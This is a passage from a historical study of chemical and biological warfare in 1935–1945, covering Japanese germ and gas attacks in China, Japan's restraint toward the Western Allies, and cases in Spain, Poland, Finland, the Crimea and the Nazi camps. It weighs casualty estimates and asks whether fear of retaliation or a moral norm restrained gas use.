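Chinese officials were better prepared for the next attack. On 28 November 1940, three Japanese aircraft dropped small granules on Jinhua, a city inland from Ningbo. People collected the granules, which nobody had done at Ningbo, and took them to a hospital, where staff found bacteria that looked like plague. No epidemic followed. Tsuneishi thinks the authorities had probably warned residents to stay indoors.

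In the fall of 1941 the Japanese attacked Changde, in Hunan province, about 1,000 kilometers inland from Shanghai, again to test the weapon on a city. Tsuneishi writes that the Chinese applied the lessons of the previous year and kept casualties in single figures. He concludes that by the end of 1941 the trials had shown that such attacks on cities were quite ineffective.

TIME (2002), by contrast, reports 7,643 deaths in the Changde area and calls the attack the most devastating use of germ warfare in the Second World War. Its reporter interviewed Huang Yuefeng, a villager who had caught plague late in 1941 after fleas bit him while he was dressing a friend's body for burial. A doctor got him out of a quarantine center and nursed him back to health, but four of his relatives died. Local people called the disease the "rat plague" because the rats had died first.

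The two figures probably measure different things. Tsuneishi describes an attack on a city and how the Chinese contained it, whereas TIME's figure covers deaths across the surrounding area. Plague can keep spreading through rats, so an attack that killed very few people in the city could still have caused many deaths in the countryside. If Huang's memory is right, his friend and four relatives would make up most of a single-figure total, so that total is almost certainly too low for the whole area. Confirming 7,643 deaths is much harder because it requires showing that each outbreak began with the attack.

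### The Zhejiang–Jiangxi campaign, 1942

In April 1942 American bombers raided Japan and flew on toward airfields in eastern China. The Japanese army responded by invading Zhejiang and Jiangxi provinces to destroy the airfields. Ishii's organization took part by spreading disease, mainly cholera, in the battle zone. Tsuneishi describes these attacks as the organization's first on the scale of a combat operation.

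Japanese troops then advanced into an area that their own side had contaminated. More than 10,000 reportedly fell ill within a short time, and more than 1,700 died, about fifteen times as many as at Ningbo.

These figures come from a Japanese medic whom American forces captured at the end of 1944. He said he had seen the statistics at the headquarters of the Nanjing unit. He believed the true number of deaths was considerably higher, because it was common practice to "pare down unpleasant figures."

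An American occupation report, the Allied Translator and Interpreter Section's *Survey of Japanese Medical Units* (1947), contradicts him, stating that regular inoculation and strict quarantine had spared Japanese troops any serious epidemic of cholera or plague. But its evidence for this is a handful of captured documents and the statements of two prisoners, one captured in Burma, and none of it concerns Zhejiang. One of the documents is a secret report of October 1942 on eradicating cholera in south China, so the army was worried about the disease there that autumn. The medic's account is more specific and he had less reason to be wrong about Zhejiang, though his exact numbers depend on his memory of papers he had seen some time before.

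Tsuneishi remarks that all the victims were Japanese soldiers, but this can be true only of the cases the medic described. The statistics the medic saw were about Japanese troops, so they could not show how many Chinese villagers fell ill. Yang and Wang note that Tsuneishi himself, in a later book, traced plague attacks to Guangxin, Guangfeng and Yushan in Jiangxi.

According to Tsuneishi, the army general staff lost all confidence in biological weapons after the campaign. The generals' objections in this account were practical. They wanted a method that would do the enemy more harm and be safe for Japanese troops, and Unit 731 was still working on one in 1945. Italian leaders had held back germ weapons in Ethiopia partly because they too feared for their own soldiers.

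### How many people died in all

Estimates for the whole of China are far higher than the counts for single attacks. Grunden and Tuovinen put deaths and casualties, most of them civilian, at tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands across all the territories where Japan may have used disease. Harris reports an estimate of several hundred thousand deaths, including people killed in experiments. Global Times' *New archives on notorious Unit 731 reveal Japanese military's cover-up* (2026) gives the usual figure in Chinese state media, more than 300,000 killed in China. The China Daily article describes Western totals as much too low, and attributes 210,000 cholera deaths in Yunnan, in the southwest, to Japanese attacks and another 200,000 deaths to cholera in 1943.

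| Area | Deaths | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo | 74 | Wilson | Deaths among 78 cases |
| Ningbo | 106 | Tsuneishi | Victims listed by name in 1994 |
| Ningbo | 112 | Study of 2018 | Deaths among 165 cases |
| Changde | Fewer than 10 | Tsuneishi | Casualties of the attack on the city |
| Changde area | 7,643 | TIME | Deaths in the city and surrounding area |
| Zhejiang, 1942 | More than 1,700 | Tsuneishi | Japanese soldiers only |
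| China | More than 300,000 | Global Times | All deaths from Japanese biological weapons |
| Asia | Several hundred thousand | Harris | Deaths from attacks and experiments |

The two cholera epidemics in the China Daily article add up to 410,000 deaths, so a national total depends mainly on whether they count as attacks. The case for including Yunnan is weak because China's National Epidemic Prevention Bureau concluded that the cholera there had most likely come from Burma. A very large attack in 1943 would also be surprising if the general staff had given up on the weapon the year before, although local commanders might have acted on their own.

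Cholera, plague and typhoid were common in wartime China, even where no Japanese aircraft had been. Refugees and armies spread disease, and hunger made people more vulnerable to it. Yang and Wang acknowledge that some Chinese studies used ordinary epidemic records as evidence of germ warfare, and so counted deaths from natural outbreaks as deaths from attacks. They attribute the mistake to poor access to archives and a lack of research funds, and say more recent work is more careful. Yang has published extensively on Unit 731 and does not play down its crimes, which gives their criticism some credibility.

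The evidence for individual attacks supports a toll in the thousands. The toll could reach the tens of thousands if the attacks caused most of the later outbreaks around Changde and in Zhejiang and Jiangxi. Estimates in the hundreds of thousands depend on counting epidemics that nobody has convincingly traced to Japan. An undercount is also possible, because Unit 731 burned its records and some attacks may have gone unnoticed.

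### An opponent that could retaliate

China was as defenseless against disease as against gas. In 1939 a Chinese writer, Zhao Jianzhong, suggested that China respond to poison with poison of its own. In 1947 Ye Weifa, a bacteriologist at a military medical school in Shanghai, was still arguing that China needed a biological weapons program.

By 1939 the Soviet Union had gas and, according to Grunden and Tuovinen, had been working on biological weapons since 1925. If fear of retaliation in kind had fully governed Japanese decisions, Ishii's unit would have left the Red Army alone and begun with China.

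The Japanese army regarded the Soviet Union as a power in biological warfare, or at least told its soldiers so. In December 1943 American forces captured a Japanese pamphlet called "The Truth About Bacterial Warfare." It described a research station near Vladivostok with tens of thousands of scientists and said that germs were part of the Red Army's strategy. The pamphlet is propaganda written at least two years after Nomonhan, so it cannot show what Ishii's superiors believed in August 1939.

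One possible explanation is that the Japanese did not expect the Soviets to notice the attack. A gas attack is obvious to the people under it, but soldiers who fall ill after drinking from a river in summer may seem to have an ordinary camp disease. Grunden and Tuovinen write that biological weapons in general suit covert use because victims may not detect them at first. The Allied Translator and Interpreter Section, drawing on a captured Japanese manual, concluded that germ attacks were "a constant temptation" because they were hard to trace to their source.

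Secrecy could therefore protect an attacker from retaliation, much as the victim's weakness could. A government will not retaliate for an attack it has not recognized, and it may hesitate if it cannot prove who was responsible. The Japanese army could have feared Soviet reprisal and still attacked at Nomonhan, but this is an inference. Neither Tsuneishi nor Grunden and Tuovinen quote an order in which a Japanese commander weighed the risk of Soviet retaliation. The army was already losing the battle, and its officers may simply have thought that a small attack on one river was worth trying.

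### How the army kept the program secret

Ishii's organization used real medical work as cover. Its units were named for epidemic prevention and water supply, and the army later gave them numbers that revealed even less. Doctors at the first experimental site used false names. In August 2026 a museum at the site of Unit 731 released the service records of 156 members of its branch at Hailar, near the Soviet and Mongolian borders. According to Xinhua's *New evidence reaffirms Japan's germ warfare crimes in China* (2026), the army had recruited staff for the branch under the names of ordinary infantry units. Global Times describes Hailar as a frontline base for possible biological attacks on the Soviet Union.

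Avoiding retaliation was only one possible reason for the concealment. Armies usually hide new weapons from their enemies. According to Tsuneishi, the people involved also understood that their experiments on human beings were inhumane, and so needed secret units to carry them out. If he is right, they recognized a norm against such experiments and responded by hiding the work rather than stopping it.

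The army also tried to turn suspicion on its enemies. The captured pamphlet accused retreating Chinese troops of putting cholera in wells near Shanghai in 1937 and suggested that the Soviet Union was using the Chinese army to test its methods. The American translators thought that such stories disguised Japan's own intentions. Tsuneishi points out that an attacker can gain from confusion about whether anyone has used a biological weapon, or can present its own attack as retaliation. The tactic fails once the victim has physical evidence, as the Chinese did at Jinhua.

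Japan's secrecy about its attacks on Chinese cities began to break down within about a month of the attack on Ningbo. The attacks continued for almost two more years because China could not retaliate in kind, although it could identify the weapon.

Japan kept the details from American investigators for longer. The investigators' first two reports on Unit 731, in November 1945 and May 1946, discussed its bombs but left out the human experiments and the attacks in China. Kitano Masaji, who had commanded the unit after Ishii, later told Tsuneishi that Japan's intelligence chief had instructed him not to mention either subject. Ishii and others confirmed the main facts only after the Soviet Union announced that it meant to prosecute, and by the end of the inquiry the Americans had given them immunity in exchange for their data.

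## Japan's restraint toward the United States and Britain

When Japan went to war with the United States and Britain in December 1941, it was still using gas in China. The same army, with the same weapons, was now fighting one opponent that could not retaliate in kind and two that could. This is as close to a controlled comparison as the period offers, but it is imperfect because the Pacific islands differed from China in terrain and supply, and American troops were much better protected than Chinese troops.

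### Orders against using gas

The first known restriction dates from July 1941, five months before Pearl Harbor. When Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina that month, Sugiyama Hajime, chief of the army general staff, issued a directive explicitly prohibiting gas. Only a year earlier the emperor had approved its use in south China. Bix, in a passage reprinted by Far Outliers, presumes that the high command did not want to use gas on Western nations that could retaliate in kind. This is likely, but the army had little need for gas in Indochina, because the French authorities had agreed to let the Japanese in.

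The army remained interested in gas at the time. In June 2026 the news site New Kerala reported on newly found records from a gas-munitions plant at Sone, in Japan. According to Matsuno, the plant took on more workers and raised output in fiscal 1941, when Japan was planning to expand into Southeast Asia and preparing for a possible war with the Soviet Union.

When Japan attacked the Western powers in December 1941, the army ordered its field commanders not to use gas on them, according to GHQ, AFPAC. Grunden writes that the rule in the Pacific allowed gas only for defense, and only if the Allies used it first.

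The chief of the general staff had authorized gas in China himself, but most of the officers the Americans questioned said that using it on a Western power would have required the emperor's personal decision, because these powers could retaliate against the Japanese homeland. In 1942 the army's gas warfare school at Narashino stopped teaching offensive use. School officials told the Americans that the emperor was worried about troops using gas without authority.

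### Guadalcanal, Singapore and Burma

Some Japanese troops did use gas without authority. Grunden reports that they used toxic smoke against Americans on Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands, on 23 and 28 January 1943. The Japanese were losing the island and soon left it. Grunden thinks these were probably the unplanned acts of a few desperate men.

SIPRI's *The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971) and the American list that Grunden cites differ on what the Japanese soldiers used. The SIPRI book mentions sneezing-smoke candles in the island campaigns generally, but reports that soldiers on Guadalcanal used hand grenades containing lethal hydrogen cyanide. The American list mentions only a "choking gas" and does not explain how the soldiers released it. Both accounts agree that the attacks were small and that the high command had not approved them. The United States did not retaliate.

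The evidence for other attacks on Western forces is very thin. SIPRI mentions an unconfirmed report that the Japanese bombed Singapore with mustard gas in December 1941. The Chinese alleged that the Japanese used gas in Burma in 1942, during their advance through Toungoo. Chinese troops were defending Toungoo, so even if the allegation is true, the attack may not have been on the British. The Japanese made their own allegations of chemical and biological attacks, possibly in reply.

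### The decisions of 1944

By 1944 Japan was on the defensive in the Pacific, and some of its officers wanted to use gas. Tojo told the Americans that the general staff had pressed for it, especially during the fighting for the Mariana Islands that summer, and that he had expressly forbidden it with Sugiyama's support. Tojo was chief of the general staff from February to July 1944, so he would have been refusing his own subordinates.

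The account of this episode comes from Tojo and presents him as the man who held the others back. If it is accurate, the episode would be the best test of Japanese motives, because professional officers thought gas would help and their superior still refused.

Other decisions from the same year support him. In February 1944 the Japanese government falsely declared that it had not used gas, and said it would not do so in future, on the "supposition" that the Allies also refrained. SIPRI thinks the statement was probably a response to a *New York Times* article about the growing likelihood that the Americans would start using gas. In mid-1944 the army and navy stopped making toxic agents.

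That summer the army also recalled its gas munitions from troops in the field to rear depots. According to GHQ, AFPAC, Japanese leaders feared that Germany would turn to gas in desperation and that the Allies would retaliate against Japan as well. They also worried that an isolated unit in trouble might use gas and provoke a full-scale response, as might have happened on Guadalcanal. They were even willing to overlook small local uses of gas by the Allies to avoid a general gas war.

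The army later considered using gas on the beaches if the Americans invaded Japan itself, but rejected the idea because its stocks were too small and it needed its few remaining aircraft for suicide attacks on ships. American firebombing had already shown how exposed Japanese cities were.

The table sets Japan's conduct toward Western forces beside its conduct in China in the same years.

| Date | Toward Western forces | In China |
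|---|---|---|
| July 1941 | Sugiyama bans gas in southern Indochina | The army in south China has had permission since July 1940 |
| October–December 1941 | Field commanders receive an order not to use gas | Troops use blister agents at Yichang |
| 1942–1943 | Two small attacks on Guadalcanal, without approval | Use of vomiting and blister agents rises |
| June 1944 | Tojo, by his own account, refuses gas for the Marianas | Troops use blister agents near Hengyang |

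In June 1944, American troops landed on Saipan, in the Marianas, and the Japanese defenders, though facing destruction, did not use gas on them. That same month, Japanese troops in China's Hunan province used blister agents near the town of Hengyang, where two American officers later inspected the casualties.

### Tojo's three reasons

Tojo's stated reasons for forbidding gas, which were international law, American industry and Japan's exposure as an island, are not equally convincing.

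The legal reason Tojo gave is the easiest to reject. Japan's treaty obligations on gas had been firmer toward China than toward the United States, so if law had restrained him, it should have protected China at least as well. Tojo was also about to stand trial for war crimes, which gave him an obvious motive to say that he had respected the law.

American industrial capacity is a much better explanation for Japan's restraint, because China had no comparable industry and Japan could not have matched American output. General Headquarters, U.S. Army Forces, Pacific (GHQ, AFPAC) concluded that Japan was never capable of large-scale gas warfare against a first-class military power.

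Japan's exposure to air attack became a stronger reason for restraint during the war. In 1941 American bombers had no base for regular attacks on Japanese cities, and SIPRI notes that the danger had not seemed great before the war. After the Americans captured the Marianas in 1944, they could build airfields within range. Japan had distributed fewer than ten million civilian gas masks and built only four public gas shelters. If Tojo opposed gas from the beginning, as he claimed, the threat of air attack probably mattered less at first than he suggested in 1946.

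He may also have been telling his questioners what they wanted to hear. Beebe and his colleagues in the Chemical Warfare Service had spent the war preparing to retaliate, and would have liked to think that Japan had feared them. Major General Akiyama Kinsei, a former head of the Narashino school, gave a similar answer in October 1945, saying that the American threat of massive retaliation had probably kept gas attacks from spreading across the Pacific.

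Evidence from the war years makes the fear more credible. *The Japanese Attitude Towards Gas* (Brunskill and Davidson-Pratt, 1945), dated 5 February 1945, reported the general opinion of Allied intelligence agencies that the Japanese were "extremely unlikely to start using gas" and were afraid that the Allies would. The report was written before Japan's defeat, so it did not depend on testimony from Japanese generals trying to save themselves. The Allies were judging Japan from outside, but their view is consistent with the recall of munitions the previous summer.

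One Japanese officer told the Americans after the war, "we knew that the Americans would not use gas warfare." He may have meant only that they would not use it first, and could still have expected a terrible response if Japan did. GHQ, AFPAC supposed that President Roosevelt's statements had given the Japanese "great comfort," because he had not only threatened to retaliate but also promised not to use gas first.

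### Supply and military usefulness

SIPRI gives more weight to practical obstacles than Grunden does. According to its history, most senior Japanese officers were unenthusiastic about gas, which they thought might work against a badly protected enemy but not against a modern army. The army kept most of its stocks in China or with the forces that might have to fight the Soviet Union. It had no particular need for gas during its early victories in the Pacific, and by the time it did, American attacks on shipping had made supplies hard to move. SIPRI cites the US Army's historians, who remarked that a supply system unable to feed the troops in New Guinea could hardly have supported gas warfare.

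This explanation fits 1942 and 1943 well, but it does not easily explain the orders against using gas. An army without gas does not need to forbid its use, and the first two bans came when Japan was winning and could still move its ships freely. According to surviving records, almost half as many chemical shells went to Southeast Asia as to China by the end of fiscal 1941. A shortage also cannot explain why the army took munitions away from troops who already had them.

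Grunden offers his own military reason for Japan's restraint, although he considers fear of retaliation more important. In China the Japanese tended to use gas when attacking across open country, whereas on the islands they were defending cramped positions at close range. But Japanese tacticians knew that gas was valuable in defense, and at Yichang it had saved a garrison that was about to lose. If Tojo's account of the Marianas is right, the general staff thought gas would be useful there too.

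American masks must have made gas less attractive to Japan, apart from any fear of retaliation. Because the Americans could both protect themselves and retaliate, while the Chinese could do neither, comparing the two cases cannot fully separate the effect of protection from that of the threat of retaliation. The stated reason for the 1944 recall helps to separate them. Japanese leaders recalled gas because they feared it would work well enough to provoke a response, not because they thought it useless.

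The comparison is weaker evidence on whether a norm restrained Japan, because Japanese officers might have felt that gas was wrong against Westerners but acceptable against Chinese, which would have produced the same pattern. None of the officers Grunden quotes makes that distinction. They called irritants lawful in China and explained their restraint in the Pacific mainly by what the Americans could do to Japan.

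### Roosevelt's warning and the attacks on China

Japan's fear of retaliation protected American troops because the United States had gas of its own. The United States also tried to protect China, which could not retaliate in kind, by threatening to retaliate for it. Such a threat on an ally's behalf is called extended deterrence.

In the spring of 1942, China's foreign minister, T. V. Soong, brought a telegram from his government to Sumner Welles, the US under secretary of state, who recorded the text in *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Under Secretary of State (Welles)*. The telegram reported gas shells at Jiande and Jinhua, in Zhejiang province, and gas bombs at Jiande. China wanted the United States to give Japan a warning like the one the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, had just given Germany, in which he promised to answer any gas attack on the Soviet Union as if it were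 an attack on Britain. Welles replied that only the president could decide.

On 5 June 1942, Roosevelt warned that if Japan persisted in using gas against China or any other ally, the United States would treat this as an attack on itself. He promised "retaliation in kind and in full measure" (*Statement by President Roosevelt on June 5, 1942*). A Chinese spokesman responded that Japan had already used gas on 800 occasions, according to the Evening Post's *Critical Time Ahead* (1942).

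Japan continued its chemical attacks in China after the warning. Grunden finds that its use of vomiting and blister agents there increased through 1942 and 1943, though part of this rise may reflect better reporting, since more American officers were in China to investigate after Pearl Harbor. The Chinese government's totals suggest a lower average rate. They leave 436 attacks for the period after November 1941, or about ten a month compared with seventeen before. These totals may follow different rules, and an average could hide a rise in 1943 followed by a steep fall. Both sources still indicate that hundreds of attacks followed the warning.

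Roosevelt repeated his threat a year later. Grunden dates this second warning to April 1943, but *Gas Warfare*, a British wireless report, is dated 8 June, and SIPRI also places the warning in June. That December, Chinese officers showed British, American and Russian observers gas canisters and shells captured in Hunan, according to a news dispatch headlined *Jap. Gas Equipment*. The officers said the worst of the gases had disabled men for an hour or more but reported no deaths. In April 1944 China's Central News Agency accused the Japanese of using poison gas northwest of Zhengzhou, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Alleged Japanese Use of Gas* (1944). The attack near Hengyang came two months later.

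The threat failed partly because the United States could not yet carry it out. Grunden calls it "largely hollow," because in 1942 the Americans had too little gas in the Pacific to respond on a large scale. Even in mid-1945, according to SIPRI, the stocks readily available there could have contaminated only about eleven square kilometers. Commanders had not wanted to give up shipping space for weapons they might never use.

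The Japanese may not have known how small their enemies' stocks were, since governments on both sides generally overestimated them. But they could see that the United States had not retaliated for Japan's use of gas in China, and SIPRI thinks they probably judged American intentions more by that than by what Roosevelt said. The Allies gave them little reason to think otherwise. In July 1942, a month after the first warning, China's ambassador in London submitted a written appeal about Japanese gas to the Pacific War Council. Britain, the United States and three other governments ignored it, according to Wakabayashi.

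The United States also had to consider Britain. General George Marshall, the wartime US Army chief of staff, said in 1947 that Churchill and the British had strongly opposed using gas on Japan for fear that Germany would then use it on England. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, confirmed under interrogation that Germany would have done so. Retaliating for China would therefore have put British cities at risk. Moon (1996), in *United States Chemical Warfare Policy in World War II*, finds that American conduct sometimes conflicted with declared policy, and attributes the shape of that policy largely to the alliance.

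Gas use in China eventually fell, and Grunden suggests that Roosevelt's warnings may have contributed. The timing points more to Japan's growing danger at home. The chief of the general staff prohibited gas in July 1944, two years after the first warning but in the same month that Saipan fell. Tojo said that Roosevelt's statement had strengthened his existing view that using gas would disadvantage Japan. In the answers Grunden quotes, neither Tojo nor Akiyama said that the statement had led the army to spare the Chinese.

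Japan's military needs were also changing. It had stopped making gas, and its main offensive in China was over by early 1945. Chinese troops had almost no protection against gas until the United States entered the war, but they were becoming somewhat harder to attack with it.

It is unclear how far the July 1944 ban applied to China. Hata and Tojo said the policy of using irritants there lasted until at least late 1944, and China reported attacks until May 1945. The army may have understood the ban to cover only what it called poison gas, in which case its troops in China could have kept using "special smoke" without disobeying.

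## Other defenseless opponents and captives, 1935–1945

Testing whether weakness makes a gas attack more likely requires looking beyond Ethiopia and China to weak opponents whose enemies had gas but did not use it. The nearest candidates are the Spanish Civil War, Germany's invasion of Poland and the Soviet invasion of Finland, though only Finland is a close match.

### Spain, 1936–1939

In July 1936 a group of army officers, soon led by General Francisco Franco, rebelled against Spain's Republican government. Italy and Germany sent the rebels men and aircraft, and the Soviet Union armed the government. Italy was still dropping mustard gas on the Ethiopian resistance that autumn. Franco and many of his officers had served in Morocco, where Spain had used gas in the 1920s.

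Many Spaniards expected a gas war. In Catalonia the authorities hurriedly took precautions in 1936, and soldiers and civilians received masks and instructions (Yegros Pérez and Jaume Martín, 2024, in *Didàctica de la Guerra Civil espanyola*).

Price and Tannenwald's *Norms and Deterrence* lists the Spanish Civil War among the wars in which nobody used chemical weapons even though there was no threat of retaliation in kind. Spain's own capacity was poor. Its gas factory at La Marañosa, near Madrid, never made mustard gas as pure as intended, and the plant wore out early. According to ACAMI's *Agentes BQ Arma simple silente y letal* (2022), the factory became a school of chemical warfare in about 1932, after Spain had joined the Geneva Protocol.

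But there was a threat of retaliation. SIPRI finds only one report of gas in the war believable, and in that case the government side fired first. In August 1936 a London newspaper reported that 34 government guns had fired tear-gas shells at rebel positions in the Guadarrama mountains, north of Madrid. It quoted a rebel spokesman and an observer on the government side. The rebels then threatened to retaliate with their own stocks. Both sides therefore had some gas or claimed to, and both had foreign backers who could have supplied more.

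Other allegations are weaker. In December newspapers reported that lethal gas shells had been fired at Madrid, and that government forces had used gas on a massive scale the month before. A speech published by the International Brigade Memorial Trust, which commemorates the Republic's foreign volunteers, also presents gas attacks on Madrid as fact. In March 1937 a New Zealand newspaper, the Northern Advocate, carried an unconfirmed story headlined *ITALIANS LEAVE GAS SUPPLIES BEHIND* (1937). If the story was true, Italian troops took gas to Spain but did not use it even when they were losing, as at Guadalajara that month.

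In a telegram that reached Washington on 8 September 1936, Wendelin, third secretary of the American embassy in Madrid, advised against sending gas masks for the staff. He doubted that the rebels would gas the city because he thought an attack would turn world opinion against them and endanger their own supporters there, especially the political prisoners. He suspected that someone had spread rumors of a gas attack to frighten civilians.

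Both of Wendelin's reasons fit the rest of the war. Both sides were competing for foreign sympathy, and reports of gas in Ethiopia had just provoked a strong public reaction abroad. Each side also had sympathizers in the enemy's cities, whereas Italy had few in the Ethiopian villages it bombed. The two sides do not seem to have had an agreement about gas. On 5 September the government rejected proposals to "humanize" the war because it was too busy suppressing the rebellion, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *USE OF POISON GAS* (1936).

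### Poland, 1939

Germany suffered its first gas casualties of the war on 8 September 1939, a week after it invaded Poland. German engineers were clearing obstacles from a bridge at Jaslo, in southern Poland, when charges exploded and sprayed them with mustard gas. They ignored the strange-smelling liquid and slept that night in their contaminated clothes. By morning the first of them had burns. The gas injured fourteen men, two of whom died, according to the historian Florian Schmaltz in a volume edited by Friedrich and colleagues.

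Hermann Ochsner, who commanded the German chemical troops, flew to Jaslo with two colleagues to investigate. In a 1948–1949 account for the US Army, quoted by SIPRI, he said that the Polish army used the agent for training in gas defense. He concluded that the Polish high command had not ordered its use. Schmaltz also calls it an accident, in which retreating troops mistook mustard-gas mines for ordinary explosives.

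Poland therefore had some mustard gas, but a training supply would not have allowed it to answer a German gas campaign. Germany also had a much better excuse for using gas than Italy did in Ethiopia, because it could show doctors actual gas burns, while Italy had complained about dumdum bullets. If the Geneva Protocol, like a contract, stopped binding one party once the other broke it, Germany could have argued that Poland had broken it first.

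The German government used the incident only for propaganda, claiming in leaflets and broadcasts that Britain had supplied the mines. Ochsner recalled that headquarters waited tensely for news of further attacks, and that it was "a great relief" to decide that Jaslo was a local affair. He was writing for his former enemies and had reason to make German officers look restrained, but Germany's actions in 1939 support his account.

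Germany also faced allegations. A newspaper correspondent reported that mustard-gas bombs had fallen on the suburbs of Warsaw on 3 September, and the Polish government in exile later made a similar charge. In May 1942 German military authorities reportedly said that their forces had used gas once in Poland, by mistake. SIPRI found no further details. Even if accurate, these reports describe isolated incidents.

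Germany had little need of gas in Poland. Its tanks and aircraft were winning quickly, and Warsaw surrendered within four weeks. Mustard gas on the roads would also have hindered the German advance.

Poland's allies gave Germany a further reason for caution. Poland could not retaliate in kind, but Britain and France, which had declared war on Germany on 3 September, both had gas. According to SIPRI, German leaders wrongly believed as late as 1940 that their enemies already had nerve gases, a new and far deadlier class of agent that Germany was struggling to produce. Either reason would have been enough, so Poland is a poor test of how Germany would have treated a weak opponent with no allies.

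### Finland, 1939–1940

Finland is a better test because the attacker suffered serious defeats. The Soviet Union invaded on 30 November 1939 and expected a short campaign. The Finns stopped the Red Army in front of their fortified line and destroyed whole divisions farther north. Badoglio had turned to gas in Ethiopia after a much smaller setback. The Soviet Union had chemical weapons, and Finland is not known to have had any.

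No one appears to have used gas in this war. SIPRI's catalog includes even very doubtful allegations, but it has no entry for Finland. This is striking because Finland badly wanted foreign help, and both sides in Spain had readily accused each other of using gas.

Soviet reasoning is almost undocumented. SIPRI relies on one insider, Colonel V. V. Pozdnyakov, who headed the chemical service of a Soviet army corps until the Germans captured him in 1942. He explained Soviet restraint toward Germany by lost stores, difficult transport and poor gas discipline, but above all by the disorder that German retaliation would have caused. Finland could not have threatened such retaliation, but poor gas discipline may have mattered in 1939. Japanese officers had rated the training of the Soviet Far Eastern Army as low in 1938, and badly trained troops are in danger from their own gas.

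The Soviet Union also had political reasons for restraint. Its war commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, had publicly reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol in 1938. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for invading Finland, and Britain and France were considering sending troops there. A gas attack would have strengthened the case for sending them. The Red Army broke the Finnish line in February 1940 with massed artillery and infantry, without needing gas. The cold may also have discouraged its use, since mustard gas is much less effective in a northern winter.

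None of this documents a Soviet decision, but the war in Finland shows that a state with gas might not use it, even when losing to an opponent that has none.

### The United States and Japan, 1945

By mid-1945 Japan could do little to retaliate against the United States, and American planners were preparing to invade its home islands. According to Time's *blood gas morality*, military thinkers generally agreed that American use of gas on Japanese cave defenses would save Allied lives. The American Chemical Warfare Committee calculated that unrestricted gas warfare would force a surrender within three months, though the army's operations staff doubted it. Germany's defeat had removed the danger to British cities, and Roosevelt, who had promised not to use gas first, was dead. The National WWII Museum cites polls in which public disapproval of using gas fell from 75 percent in September 1944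 to 54 percent in June 1945. Price and Tannenwald conclude that the United States held back without any threat of retaliation, but according to SIPRI, US intelligence overrated Japan's gas forces and thought they could still do great harm to the landing troops and to civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea. Supply was also an obstacle, because planners wanted 1,139,000 chemical bombs for the first month and had 248,000 in the Pacific. The chiefs of staff never seriously debated using gas first and never asked President Harry Truman to approve it. Truman's chief of staff, Admiral William Leahy, had opposed the idea as soon as he heard of it. Moral objections to gas probably influenced the outcome, but they did not extend to burning civilians. The Americans had also found other ways to destroy cities. One firebombing raid on Tokyo in March had caused 93,000 casualties, and on 16 July they tested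 the atomic bomb.

### The Crimean quarries, 1942

The most serious allegation that Germany used gas in battle comes from the Crimea. In May 1942 German forces surrounded Soviet troops on the Kerch Peninsula, in the eastern Crimea. Some of the troops took refuge in stone quarries at Adzhimushkai, where much of the local population joined them. According to a Soviet account quoted by SIPRI, the Germans sealed the exits and "systematically introduced vast quantities of poison gas." The account also reports five mass graves in the galleries, with more than 3,000 bodies.

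Ochsner denied that this was German policy. He wrote that gas could have been useful for driving soldiers and partisans out of the catacombs at Odessa and the caves at Kerch, but that orders specifically prohibited it. His denial is weak evidence on its own, since he had commanded the troops who would have used the gas. But it suggests that German officers had considered gassing these sites, since armies seldom prohibit something specifically unless someone has proposed it.

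The German statement of May 1942 about a mistake in Poland also mentioned one in the Crimea. This is the closest thing to a German admission, but it describes a mistake, not a systematic attack, and may refer to another incident. The Soviet news agency TASS had accused the Germans of firing chemical mortar bombs in the Crimea on 7 May.

The graves are evidence of mass death but not of its cause, since people trapped underground can die of thirst, hunger, explosions or ordinary smoke as well as gas. German troops may well have put gas or toxic smoke into the quarries, but the evidence does not establish which substance they used, how many people it killed or who approved it.

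The people in the quarries could not retaliate, but their government could, and it also had Churchill's promise. German intelligence took Soviet gas seriously. On 17 June 1942 the staff of the Blue Division, a Spanish unit fighting for Germany, received a warning that two companies of Soviet chemical troops had moved to Sevastopol, also in the Crimea. *El servicio de tropas antigás en la División Azul* (2018) reports the warning, with a caution that the Russian term for chemical weapons covered other means as well.

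If German troops did use gas at Adzhimushkai, they used it where few witnesses were likely to get out. The Italians at Zeret and the Japanese at Beitan had also gassed people trapped underground. Attackers risk little immediate retaliation from people trapped this way, even if the enemy has gas elsewhere.

### Prisoners in German camps

Germany responded to the Jaslo incident by using mustard gas on its own prisoners, not on the battlefield. On 13 October 1939, doctors of the SS, the Nazi Party's armed organization, applied it to the arms of 23 inmates of the Sachsenhausen concentration camp, north of Berlin, to test treatments for burns. They later experimented on eight more inmates and infected some of their wounds with bacteria. Schmaltz, in the volume edited by Friedrich and colleagues, reports that some wounds grew to 18 centimeters long and that the treatments did not work.

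SS doctors began similar experiments at the Natzweiler camp in Alsace in November 1942. Three prisoners, Karl Kirn, Friedrich Karl Tries and Wilhelm Müssgen, died between 21 and 31 December. German guidelines of 1931 had forbidden experiments on people without their consent. By 1939 the army's medical service was regulating experiments on animals, but Schmaltz finds no sign of equivalent rules for its experiments on people.

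These experiments were preparations for a gas war that Germany never fought, whereas the gas chambers were used for mass murder. The German state murdered disabled people with carbon monoxide, and then used carbon monoxide and Zyklon B, a pesticide that releases hydrogen cyanide, to murder Jews, Sinti and Roma, and others. Historians now estimate that about 1.1 million people died at Auschwitz alone, most of them in its gas chambers. Gas killed far more people in the camps than on the battlefields of both world wars combined.

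These killings were not warfare, because the victims were captives, most of them civilians, and killing them gave Germany no advantage over an enemy army. The drafters of the Geneva Protocol had not imagined a government gassing people it already held. Schmaltz adds that the two gases were unsuitable as weapons in the open because they dispersed too quickly. The killings are therefore no evidence of how useful gas would have been in battle.

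A government that built gas chambers cannot have thought killing people with gas was wrong in itself, so a universal norm cannot explain why Germany held back from using gas against the Allied armies. Fear of retaliation explains it much better. When the Allies landed in Normandy in June 1944, Ochsner thought gas could have made whole stretches of the coast impassable. But German civilians had little protection, and the Allies controlled the air. SIPRI describes Allied plans to answer a gas attack within 48 hours with two raids on German cities, each by 400 bombers carrying only gas.

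The gas chambers do not rule out a norm against using gas that protected only some people. German officers could have thought gas dishonorable against British or American soldiers while their government denied that Jews had any claim to protection. The SS ran the camps, and many soldiers later insisted that the army had not known what happened there.

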